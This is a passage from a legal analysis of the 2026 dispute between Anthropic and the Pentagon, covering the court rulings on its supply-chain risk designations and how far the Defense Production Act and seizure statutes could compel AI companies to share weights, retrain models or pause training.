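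The argument from authority gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. It does not show, as Hegseth wanted it to, that Anthropic must accept the Pentagon's terms or that other companies should shun Anthropic. The argument from reliability is better, because a commander needs to know in advance that a tool will be available, but the evidence for it is only one disputed proposal and one question that led to nothing. Anthropic's case is stronger on autonomous weapons, where it knows more than the Pentagon about how the model fails, than on surveillance, where its complaint is partly that Congress has not passed a better law.

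### Two lawsuits, two results

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. It challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban in the federal district court in northern California. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an excluded company take its case straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

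In California, Anthropic won almost completely. Lin suspended all three measures on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues, and ruled for the company on August 27 on several grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Lin relied partly on the two posts, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and on Michael's four-page memorandum, which listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.
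- **Due process.** The Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. The government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping this.
- **The statute.** Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had also ignored required steps, including any real discussion of less intrusive measures.
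- **Reasoning.** The designation was arbitrary. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not argued it adequately. She also said the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government would probably appeal.

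The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

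The result depended largely on the wording of the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny recounts that the majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function to the user, and did not think it required a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company's lack of a kill switch did not help its case, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever.

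Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she took it to mean something similarly deceptive. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. She seems right about the bargaining position. A supplier that openly enforces an agreed restriction is doing what its contract allows, but the majority's definition makes it hard to see which restrictions a supplier could enforce without risking designation.

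The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower of the two statutes, so the rulings are compatible on statutory grounds. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found retaliation for speech, but the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The majority also thought the need to move quickly justified hearing the company's objections after the exclusion. Lin had seen no such need when considering the parallel designation.

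The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, even when a contractor would supply it. The California ruling went against the government-wide ban, the ban on commercial activity and the other designation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings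 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Can a company be both essential and a risk?

Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to military systems or as a supplier the military could not do without. Lin thought the second threat undermined the first, because invoking the Act would mean that the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it. She noted that officials' later conduct was also inconsistent with calling Anthropic a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

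Logically, the objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose an army buys all its radios from one factory, and the owner says he will stop deliveries if the army takes them into a particular war. The factory is then both essential and risky to depend on. An official could reasonably look for another factory or order the owner to deliver, and could threaten both at once. The Act would not prevent this, because a rated order requires a finding that a programme promotes the national defence, not that the supplier is trustworthy.

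The radio example works because the owner threatens to withhold something, and an order to deliver remedies that. An official who believed that the owner was hiding faults in the radios would not order more of them, and the same goes for an AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage or similar subversion by an adversary, so the threat to compel supply is evidence against that designation. The threat matters much less under the 2018 law as the D.C. Circuit reads it, because an open refusal to allow certain uses can be enough for a designation under that law.

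Hegseth's defenders could add that he offered the two threats as alternatives, so he never had to believe that both were justified. But this makes the designation look like a bargaining tool, and Congress allowed the secretary to use section 3252 only when excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security. Lin's chronology shows no new discovery about Claude's security between the meeting on February 24 and the announcement three days later. By then, Anthropic had refused the terms and publicly explained why.

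## Which demands on an AI company would the Act support?

The Pentagon never turned its threat against Anthropic into an order, so no court has decided how far Title I reaches into an AI company. Older cases are little help. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), the former appeals judge James Baker found surprisingly little litigation over the Act's production powers, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. Lawyers therefore have to argue mainly from the statute's text and Commerce's rules.

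The government's case is strongest when it demands information or faster delivery of something the company already sells, and weakest when it wants the company to build a different product or stop building one. Hegseth's demand for the same model on different terms falls in between.

### Reports on training and tests

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general model that could pose serious security risks. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, companies had to report continually on how they trained such models and secured the training, who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and the models' results in red-team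 tests.

Commerce began enforcing the requirement by the end of January 2024. According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), categories of safety tests had been agreed, but the tests did not yet have a common standard. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public".

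Biden's order did not specify which part of the Act it relied on. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that it was mainly section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Some critics objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and others that AI was not a national emergency. The institute found both objections legally dubious. They look weak because a duty to report does not stop a company from making anything, and officials can use the Act without an emergency.

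The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that the reporting rule relied on a national defence law, although worries about social harms such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses had driven the order. This objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against the reporting rule, because dangerous capabilities and the theft of model weights are plausibly matters of national defence.

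The company's best argument is that the rule imposed a continuing duty to report, which Commerce had never done under section 705. The department had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and its last survey of AI was in 1994. President George H.W. Bush had warned in 1992 that using the section in peacetime "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. But an unusual use can still be lawful, and section 705 is broadly worded. Nobody had sued over the rule when the institute wrote its analysis, and Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

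Two of the rule's critics, Ball and Frazier (2026), think even section 705 has a limited role in AI. In *Kicking the Tires*, they describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act, for instance by finding weak points in supply chains, and conclude that the president could not use it to make companies submit models for vetting before release. This argument is strong against a demand for the model itself, or for a delay while officials test it, but weaker against a request for results the company already has. Reports remain the demand most likely to survive a lawsuit. Baker thought the information power was clearly written and strong enough to let the government forecast breakthroughs in AI, although he expected controversy if officials used it on companies outside the traditional defence industry.

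### Priority access and reserved computing capacity

A rated order for a model that the company already sells, on its usual terms, is nearly as safe legally, because agencies already use such orders to buy software. But Baker found an ambiguity in Title I, which gives priority to "performance under contracts or orders". "Under" could imply that the contract already exists. On that reading, the government could prioritise an existing Pentagon contract but could not force a new contract on a company that had never dealt with the government.

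That reading is hard to sustain because the same sentence also lets the president "require acceptance" of orders, and a company has no need to accept a contract it has already signed. An AI company that refused to sell the military its public model on its public terms would probably lose. It would have a better chance if the order were for a model that only its own researchers used, because Commerce's rules make an exception for own-use items.

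The Act's text also supports a demand for computing capacity. The U.S. Code defines "facilities" to include all types of buildings and services relating to their use, which fits a data centre well. Officials could send a cloud provider a rated order for computing time, or use a set-aside to make it reserve capacity. *Types of allocation orders*, in the government's online edition of the rules (the eCFR), mentions reserving "facilities capacity" in anticipation of rated orders.

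A company that wanted to resist would have a stronger argument on the facts than on this wording. Commerce may allocate only when rated orders can't meet the need or would cause severe disruption. A cloud provider with idle chips could reply that the government should place a rated order for the computing time it wants, and pay for it.

The allocation power has seen little recent use, so its limits are unsettled, and lawyers disagree about whether it was used during the pandemic. Rozenshtein counts the Biden administration among those that used the broader Title I powers to redirect medical supplies. The Institute for Law & AI found that the administration never invoked the allocation power and used only the priorities power. The disagreement is probably explained by what Baker calls a "soft" form of allocation, in which officials gave priority to particular contracts so that materials reached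 vaccine manufacturers, without issuing allocation orders. Officials who needed computing capacity would probably try the same method first. The government would have a stronger case for a set-aside if rated orders had failed to provide enough capacity, but a poor case for a permanent reserve when no shortage was expected.

### Does the Act reach products a company does not make?

The other demands are harder to defend because they go beyond the company's existing service on its existing terms. Title I lets the president require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing an order to accept it. A company may be capable of making many things it has never made, so the government can argue that current production is irrelevant. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take this view on their websites.

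The government can find some support in the pandemic, when General Motors and Ford, which do not ordinarily make ventilators, produced them in partnership with companies that do. But Baker thinks officials resolved such questions case by case, and a company's cooperation with a partner is weak evidence of what the government could force a company to do alone.

Commerce's rules favour the company, since they let it refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Commerce can withdraw this ground for refusal, and the government's lawyers could argue that it would not have reserved that right unless the statute covered such orders. The company's lawyers would answer that a department cannot give itself a power by writing an exception to its own rule. Baker accepts that one can read the statute either way. If Congress wants to compel companies to make products they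 do not ordinarily supply, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

Rozenshtein links this point to the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they accept a claim of vast executive power. He notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. It would weigh against reading the Act to let the government make any capable company build any product, because that power would be enormous and the word "capable" is weak evidence that Congress granted it.

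The government could reply that Congress wrote this statute to direct industry, so nobody should be surprised when a president uses it that way. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion, but thinks the government's position becomes harder to defend the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product. That seems right. The doctrine is unlikely to defeat an order for computing time, but it could easily defeat an order for a model that the company has never built. In cases between these, the two sides would argue over whether the product was new.

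### The same model without its usage policy

If the government had sent Anthropic a rated order for Claude Gov without its restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, the government's lawyers would have argued that the order was for an existing product, because the weights and capabilities would be the same and only the contract would differ. Anthropic would probably have replied that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

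Car hire shows why both descriptions are plausible. If a hire company forbids off-road driving, a customer who wants to drive off-road is asking for the same car, but the company can fairly say that it does not hire out cars for that purpose. Whether the customer is asking for a different product depends on whether the product is the car or the hire agreement.

The evidence from Anthropic's lawsuit favours the government on this point. The restrictions existed only in the contract, so Claude Gov would have run the same way without them. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) also points out that Anthropic already allowed government customers some uses that it prohibited for civilian ones. A company that adjusts its policy for different buyers will struggle to convince a judge that the policy is inseparable from the model.

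Anthropic would have done better to rely on its terms of sale. Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". The two restrictions had applied to military users from the beginning, so they look regularly established. The statute also gives this argument a little support. Section 4557 of the U.S. Code protects the government from worse terms than those of comparable orders without entitling it to better ones, and every comparable order for Claude Gov had come with the restrictions.

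The government could answer that "terms of sale" covers matters such as price and delivery, not how a buyer uses the product. It could also have the Commerce Department withdraw the ground for refusal. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told Courthouse News that the government might try to overrule a company's objection in this way, and that litigation was realistic if neither side backed down.

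The government could also turn to the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. An official could try to make removing the restrictions a condition. In Rozenshtein's article, Bullock says that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", but Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favours the government.

Two of Commerce's rules make the route harder than the statute alone suggests. The first requires a shortage, and there was no shortage of Claude, which the Pentagon already had. The government could argue that the supply of Claude without restrictions was zero, but then every disagreement over contract terms would count as a shortage. The second rule, in the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, forbids a company that receives such an order from imposing terms that differ from those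 it used before. Like section 4557, this stops a company from punishing the government with worse terms. But it takes the company's earlier terms as the starting point, and Anthropic's included both restrictions.

Under the current rules, the company therefore has a slightly better case. The government is probably right that the model is the same product, but it would be overriding the seller's regular terms without a shortage to justify it. If Commerce first withdrew the terms-of-sale ground, the company would have to rely on section 4557 and the major questions doctrine, and each side would have a roughly even chance of winning.

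Even if the government won, the military would still have to follow other laws. Baker asks whether an allocation order could override health and safety rules, and notes that Congress usually writes "notwithstanding any other law" when it wants a statute to override others. The allocation provision contains no such words. An order could remove Anthropic's own ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but it probably would not authorise surveillance that another statute forbids.

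### A copy of the model weights

AI companies usually sell access to a model, not its weights. A customer sends a request over the internet and receives a reply, while the weights stay on servers that the company or its cloud provider controls. The government might want its own copy of the weights so that no supplier could withdraw the model or see how officials used it.

Its textual argument would start from the definition of "materials" in the U.S. Code, which includes "products, and items of supply" as well as technical information "ancillary to the use of" such things. A file of weights could be a product. It is harder to describe the file as ancillary information, because that phrase fits a manual or a technical drawing, and the weights are the main part of an AI model.

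Even if weights are a product, most companies do not supply them. Weights that have never left a company's control also seem to fit the own-use exception in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). A company that has licensed its weights to others is in a weaker position to refuse a demand. A company that installs models on a customer's own secure servers is also in a weaker position, because the government could say it was only asking for a form of delivery the company already offers.

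The company could also argue from the Act's history that Title I does not let officials demand its property. The Act had a separate title on requisitioning property, to which Congress added a power of condemnation in 1951, meaning a power to take property by legal process and pay for it. That title ended in 1953, according to the notes in the U.S. Congress compilation of the Act. If Title I already let officials demand a company's property, Congress would hardly have needed the separate title, and letting it end would have changed little.

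A demand for a permanent copy of a frontier company's weights would look more like acquiring the asset than placing a priority order, because the government could then stop paying for access. The government would argue that it was buying a licence, but a purchase under Title I is supposed to follow the price of comparable orders, and there may be none for such weights. Whether the company could claim compensation is a question of takings law.

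Officials might instead try to obtain the weights through the Act's information power, section 705, which covers reports, records and testimony. Ball and Frazier conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". A court would probably distinguish learning about a product from acquiring it. The company has the stronger case unless it already delivers weights to customers.

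### A model retrained without its safeguards

A contract clause about surveillance has no effect on a model that refuses to help with surveillance. If the military wanted that help, it would need a differently trained model, and the company might be the only one able to produce it.

The government's best argument for such an order comes from three definitions in the U.S. Code. The president may designate any technology essential to national defence as a "critical technology". A product that uses it is then a "critical technology item", and "services" includes any effort needed for the "development" or "production" of such an item. If the president designated frontier AI a critical technology, retraining Claude would count as a service. Congress evidently did not want to limit the Act to physical goods, since it added "services" to the allocation power in 1991 and widened the definition in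 2009 to include efforts needed for "other national defense programs and activities".

These definitions show that retraining is the kind of thing the government can order, but not that it can order retraining from a company that does not offer it. Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude Gov for national security work, so the government could argue that the company already adapted models for officials. Anthropic would reply that it had never offered to remove every safeguard.

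Lee and colleagues go further and argue that a model without its trained safeguards is a fundamentally different and less predictable system, because the training shapes how the model reasons and is not a filter added to a finished product. This is good evidence that retraining creates something new, but it doesn't show that every change in what a model refuses has such drastic effects. Claude Gov, for example, had fewer restrictions than the civilian version, and the military evidently found it reliable enough to use.

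The government has used the Act to make a company, Thompson, produce Agent Orange to official specifications. But the Supreme Court's ruling concerned only the companies' legal costs, so it does not establish that the order was lawful. An order to retrain Claude would also require more than following a formula, because the engineers would have to work out how to remove the safeguards without damaging the model.

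#### The Apple cases

The closest modern dispute was over the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their existing powers. Rozenshtein recounts that a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In the best-known case, in California, the FBI wanted Apple to write custom software, but it withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court settled the matter.

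An AI company could use the New York ruling to argue that a general statute does not let officials order whatever technical help they find useful. But the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because Title I itself gives the president a power to compel production, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in powers that come from elsewhere. Rozenshtein still thinks courts might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product. The Apple cases show that courts can hesitate, but they do not supply a rule that would decide a case under the Defense Production Act.

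#### Is training a form of speech?

The company could also rely on the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from forcing people to express views they reject. It would argue that in training a model it makes editorial choices about the model's output, as a newspaper editor does, and that an order to remove the model's safeguards compels the company to express different values.

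The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which social media companies challenged state laws restricting how they moderated users' posts. The Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether the protection covers AI training.

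*Moody* would help a company most if the government dictated what a public chatbot said about politics. It would help less with a model that sorted intelligence reports or guided a weapon inside a classified system, because the public would not see the output and nobody would be likely to mistake it for the company's opinion. The company could argue that writing the training material is itself expression, but the government would answer that it was ordering a tool with a particular function. Lin's ruling for Anthropic does not settle this question, because it concerned retaliation against Anthropic for its public criticism, not the content of Claude's training.

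The company has the stronger case, mainly because of the statute. A judge could find that Congress never clearly authorised an order to redesign a product, and would then not need to decide whether training is speech. If the retraining would involve the company in chemical or biological warfare capabilities, the president or a cabinet-level official he designates would also have to authorise the order.

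### Orders to stop training or move capacity to a rival

Title I is least suited to making a company stop work, although *Types of allocations orders* in the Code of Federal Regulations allows a directive to halt production of an item.

The Institute for Law & AI outlines how officials might build a licensing system for AI on this basis. They could allocate chips only to companies that met their safety requirements, or order other companies to prioritise work that did not involve dangerous models. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. Even during the pandemic, officials used the priorities power to stimulate production rather than prevent it.

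A company ordered to stop training could argue that halting a dangerous model does not relieve a shortage. The order would be easier to defend if the armed forces needed the company's chips for urgent work and could not get them through rated orders. Diverting the chips could then halt training temporarily.

#### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the government uses the Act to move rivals' computing capacity to one leading company. The Act would support some of this. The president could probably connect the leading company's work to national defence, especially if it had a military contract, and data centres count as facilities. In the Act's opening findings, Congress accepted the "diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use" to defence when needs can't otherwise be met in time. Baker thought the allocation power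 might be appropriate if another country achieved an AI breakthrough that gave it a decisive security advantage, which is close to what the scenario's president fears.

Commerce's own rules are the main obstacle to reallocating computing capacity, because officials would first have to show that priority-rated orders were not enough. A defence contract with the leading AI company could carry a priority rating, which the company could then use to obtain computing time from cloud providers. Commerce could consider reallocating capacity only if this failed or would badly disrupt the civilian economy.

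Commerce would then have to spread the burden equitably among suppliers, without making any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. If the leading company and three rivals each had 100 units of computing capacity, and Commerce diverted 30 units from each rival to the leader, the leader would have 190 and each rival would keep 70. The rivals would complain that the leader had given up nothing, but Commerce could answer that the leader was already using its capacity for defence. If Commerce instead diverted 90 units from each rival, the leader would have 370 and each rival would keep 10. The rivals could no longer serve most of their customers, and Commerce would struggle to call that equitable.

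The president might try to remove this obstacle by having Commerce change its rules. The U.S. Code requires the department to issue Title I rules through the ordinary procedure, which normally includes public notice and a chance to comment. That takes time, although agencies can sometimes skip these steps for good cause. Until the rules changed, a rival could ask a court to make the department follow the existing ones.

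The statute itself imposes fewer limits. The president might need to make the scarcity finding before reallocating chips, which are materials, but perhaps not before allocating data centres or computing services. An allocation controls how someone uses or distributes a resource, however, and Title I does not mention transferring ownership. An order that permanently gave the rivals' chips to the leader would meet the same objection as an order for the weights, because Congress let the power to requisition property lapse.

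The Act could therefore support a partial and temporary diversion of capacity in a severe crisis. It gives little support to the scenario's full transfer, which would leave the rivals unable to compete. Baker suspects that presidents hesitate to use the allocation power because its wording is so broad, but a president who believed the country was losing a race might soon use it anyway.

### Could companies agree on safety measures instead?

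Competing AI companies that agreed to slow down together, by delaying a product or limiting how much they produce, would risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law. Section 708 of the Act (section 4558 of the U.S. Code) offers them a defence when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved.

The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. He or a Senate-confirmed delegate can then consult companies about an agreement. A delegate normally has to consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, at least ten days before consulting companies, and must get the attorney general's approval. A government official chairs the meetings that develop the agreement. Interested people can attend unless the official finds grounds to close the meetings,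 and a full transcript must be kept.

Before the agreement takes effect, the official in charge must certify in writing that it is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no agreement with less effect on competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it, and they can end it at any time. Once it ends, the companies have no protection for any further actions under it.

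Even while the agreement lasts, the companies' protection is limited. It is a defence, so a company that is sued must prove that it followed the agreement and acted within its scope. The government must have authorised and actively supervised the agreement. The defence also fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. For example, two AI companies could not privately agree on prices and then claim protection under an agreement to discuss safety.

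The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use agreements under section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, conduct joint safety research, adopt common standards, and even pause larger training runs or agree on a pace for them. Information-sharing fits the section most easily. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) notes that national defence includes preparing for and responding to national emergencies, so an agreement among companies to warn one another and the government about models that could attack power grids would plausibly qualify.

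An agreement that FEMA sponsored in August 2020, during the pandemic, is a partial precedent. It allowed companies to coordinate the manufacture and distribution of protective equipment, vaccines and other medical supplies. According to Baker, FEMA had to approve the companies' activities before section 708 protected them, and it closed the meetings to the public because participants might disclose trade secrets. AI companies would want similar confidentiality when discussing how they train and secure their models.

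An agreed pause would be harder to justify. The FTC describes voluntary agreements as a way to solve "production and distribution problems", and gives the example of shipowners making vessels available to the military. A pause would reduce production. The statute's wording is broader, covering agreements "to help provide for the national defense", and a president might conclude in good faith that slower training would do so. But the attorney general would have to explain why shared tests or better security would not be enough, and competitors and customers could challenge that explanation.

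Section 708 is therefore a sound basis for cooperation on security and testing, and a possible but much less certain basis for a pause. In either case, the president would have to want the agreement, and the companies would have to accept officials at their meetings. A company that declined to join could continue training, and Title I would give the government little help in stopping it.

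## What would it take to nationalise an American AI company?

A president who wanted to stop a company from training, or to keep its weights permanently, could not rely on Title I and would have to take over the company or its assets. Congress must authorise the takeover, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for the property it takes, with money that only Congress can appropriate.

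### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on presidential seizures comes from the Korean War. Late in 1951, the steel companies and their union could not agree on new contracts. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, whose proposals the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea, and a few hours before the strike he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

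Commerce Secretary Sawyer made the companies' presidents operating managers for the United States, answerable to him. Shareholders kept their shares. Under Truman's order, the managers could keep running the mills and paying dividends unless Sawyer told them otherwise, but he could now set the terms of employment, which were the subject of the dispute.

Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. Twelve days later he wrote that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the case reached a final ruling in less than eight weeks.

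The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it.

Two statutes let the president take property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president could seize a plant whose owner had failed to fill a compulsory defence order. Title II of the Defense Production Act, then still in force, let him acquire property by a slower legal process, which the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman had also chosen not to use the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let him ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. While debating that law, Congress had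 rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures.

The government's lawyers therefore relied on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Black replied that taking private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He also found no authority for the seizure in the president's duty to execute the laws, because Truman was carrying out his own policy and not one that Congress had enacted. Black had no doubt that Congress could have authorised the seizure. After the ruling Truman gave up the mills, and the workers went on strike for nearly eight weeks.

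### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. He described three situations:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest. Jackson wrote that courts would give a seizure under an act of Congress the strongest presumption of validity.
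- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- **Congress has expressly or implicitly opposed the action.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Justice Jackson thought the president's power was at its weakest in the steel seizure, because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with defence supply and strikes.

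Suppose a president ordered the secretary of commerce to take over an AI company, citing only the danger of losing a race with China. The government's lawyers would argue that the order falls in the zone of twilight, since Congress has passed no law about seizing AI companies. They could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a president's suspension of American claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. The company's lawyers would answer that Congress has legislated on seizing businesses many times, always with conditions, and that a president who ignores those conditions acts against its will. The company has the better argument, because the law on seizures today resembles the law at the time the Supreme Court ruled against Truman.

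A short seizure in an emergency might fare better. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who voted against Truman, left open whether he would have accepted a brief seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Justice Tom Clark, also in the majority, thought the president had extensive emergency powers where Congress had prescribed no procedure. Counting the three dissenters, five justices did not rule out every seizure without a statute. A president who held an AI company's data centres for a week during a cyberattack could cite those opinions, but they would give little support to a president who wanted to keep the company.

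Justice William Douglas wrote that a seizure is a taking even if it lasts only a week, so the government must pay for it. Because the president cannot raise revenue, Douglas concluded that only Congress, the branch able to pay for a seizure, can make it lawful. He also distinguished seizure from nationalisation much as this report does: "A permanent taking would amount to the nationalization of the industry."

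### The requisition power that Congress let lapse

For its first three years, the Act itself let the president take property. Title II, as Congress passed it in 1950, allowed him to requisition equipment, supplies and parts, and the materials and facilities needed to make or operate them. He first had to find that national defence required the property, that the need was too urgent to wait or to use another source of supply, and that he had exhausted every other way of getting it on fair terms.

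The president then set the compensation. An owner who thought it too low could take 75% of it at once and sue for the rest within three years. When the government no longer needed land or buildings it had taken, it had to return them if the original owner wanted them and paid their fair value.

If Title II were still in force, officials could argue that a data centre was a facility and perhaps that model weights were equipment. They would still have had trouble using it against Anthropic in February 2026, because OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon, so the president could not easily have found that no other source existed. Title II also covered only things, not companies, so an official could have requisitioned a company's computers but not dismissed its board.

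Title II, which contained the Act's requisition power, lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to *Statement of Luke A. Nicastro* (2024), testimony to a House subcommittee. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations of the Act since 1950, and none of them restored the power. Congress therefore probably left it out deliberately.

### The seizure powers that remain

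Two seizure statutes survive outside the Act. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* is section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the present name of the 1948 law that Truman did not use. It applies in peacetime as well as in war, and it works in stages:

1. The president determines that prompt delivery of certain "articles or materials" is in the interest of national security. Congress must have authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme.
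2. He places an order with a company capable of producing them and tells it that he is using section 18.
3. If the order is worth more than $25 million, he must first notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can pass a resolution against it.
4. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order as required, he can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it to produce what the government needs.

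The government must pay a fair rental for the facility and a fair price for the goods. Anyone who wilfully refuses commits a felony and faces up to three years in prison, compared with one year under Title I. A single house of Congress probably cannot enforce its power to block an order, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the notice and the waiting period may well still apply.

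Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, eight times the $25 million threshold. Because of the waiting period, an order of that size would have taken at least two months to place, but Hegseth gave the company three days. Officials could try to split a large purchase into orders below the threshold, though a court might add them together.

The other statute, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, is now section 4882 of title 10 (formerly section 2538). It has no threshold and no waiting period, but it applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president can then order necessary products or materials from a company and, if its owner refuses to cooperate, seize a plant that makes arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or could readily be converted to make them. The owner again receives a fair rental.

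Section 4882 does not define war. In *Youngstown*, Frankfurter did not count the Korean conflict as a war in the constitutional sense, although American troops had been fighting there for almost two years. A judge who agreed with him would require a declaration by Congress. The word "imminent" gives a president more discretion, because judges are reluctant to second-guess a commander in chief who expects an attack.

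#### Would they cover an AI model?

Neither statute mentions services, and most customers use an AI model as a service, so the government would have to describe what it wanted as an article, a product or a material. Its best argument would be that a copy of the weights installed on the Pentagon's own servers is a product that a supplier delivers, much like any other.

The company would point out that Congress has widened the Defense Production Act to cover services and some technical information, but did not similarly widen section 18 when amending it in 1973 and 1990. It could also cite *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff law meant material things, not digital files sent electronically. That ruling does not control the meaning of section 18, but it concerns the same word. Section 4882 uses the word "products",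 which fits software better.

Section 18 is clearer than Title I about whether the government can order goods that a company has never made. Lawyers disagree about whether Title I covers such goods, but section 18 covers a facility that the president finds "can be readily converted" to making them. The government would therefore have a stronger legal basis under section 18 for ordering a retrained model, if a court first accepted that a model was an article.

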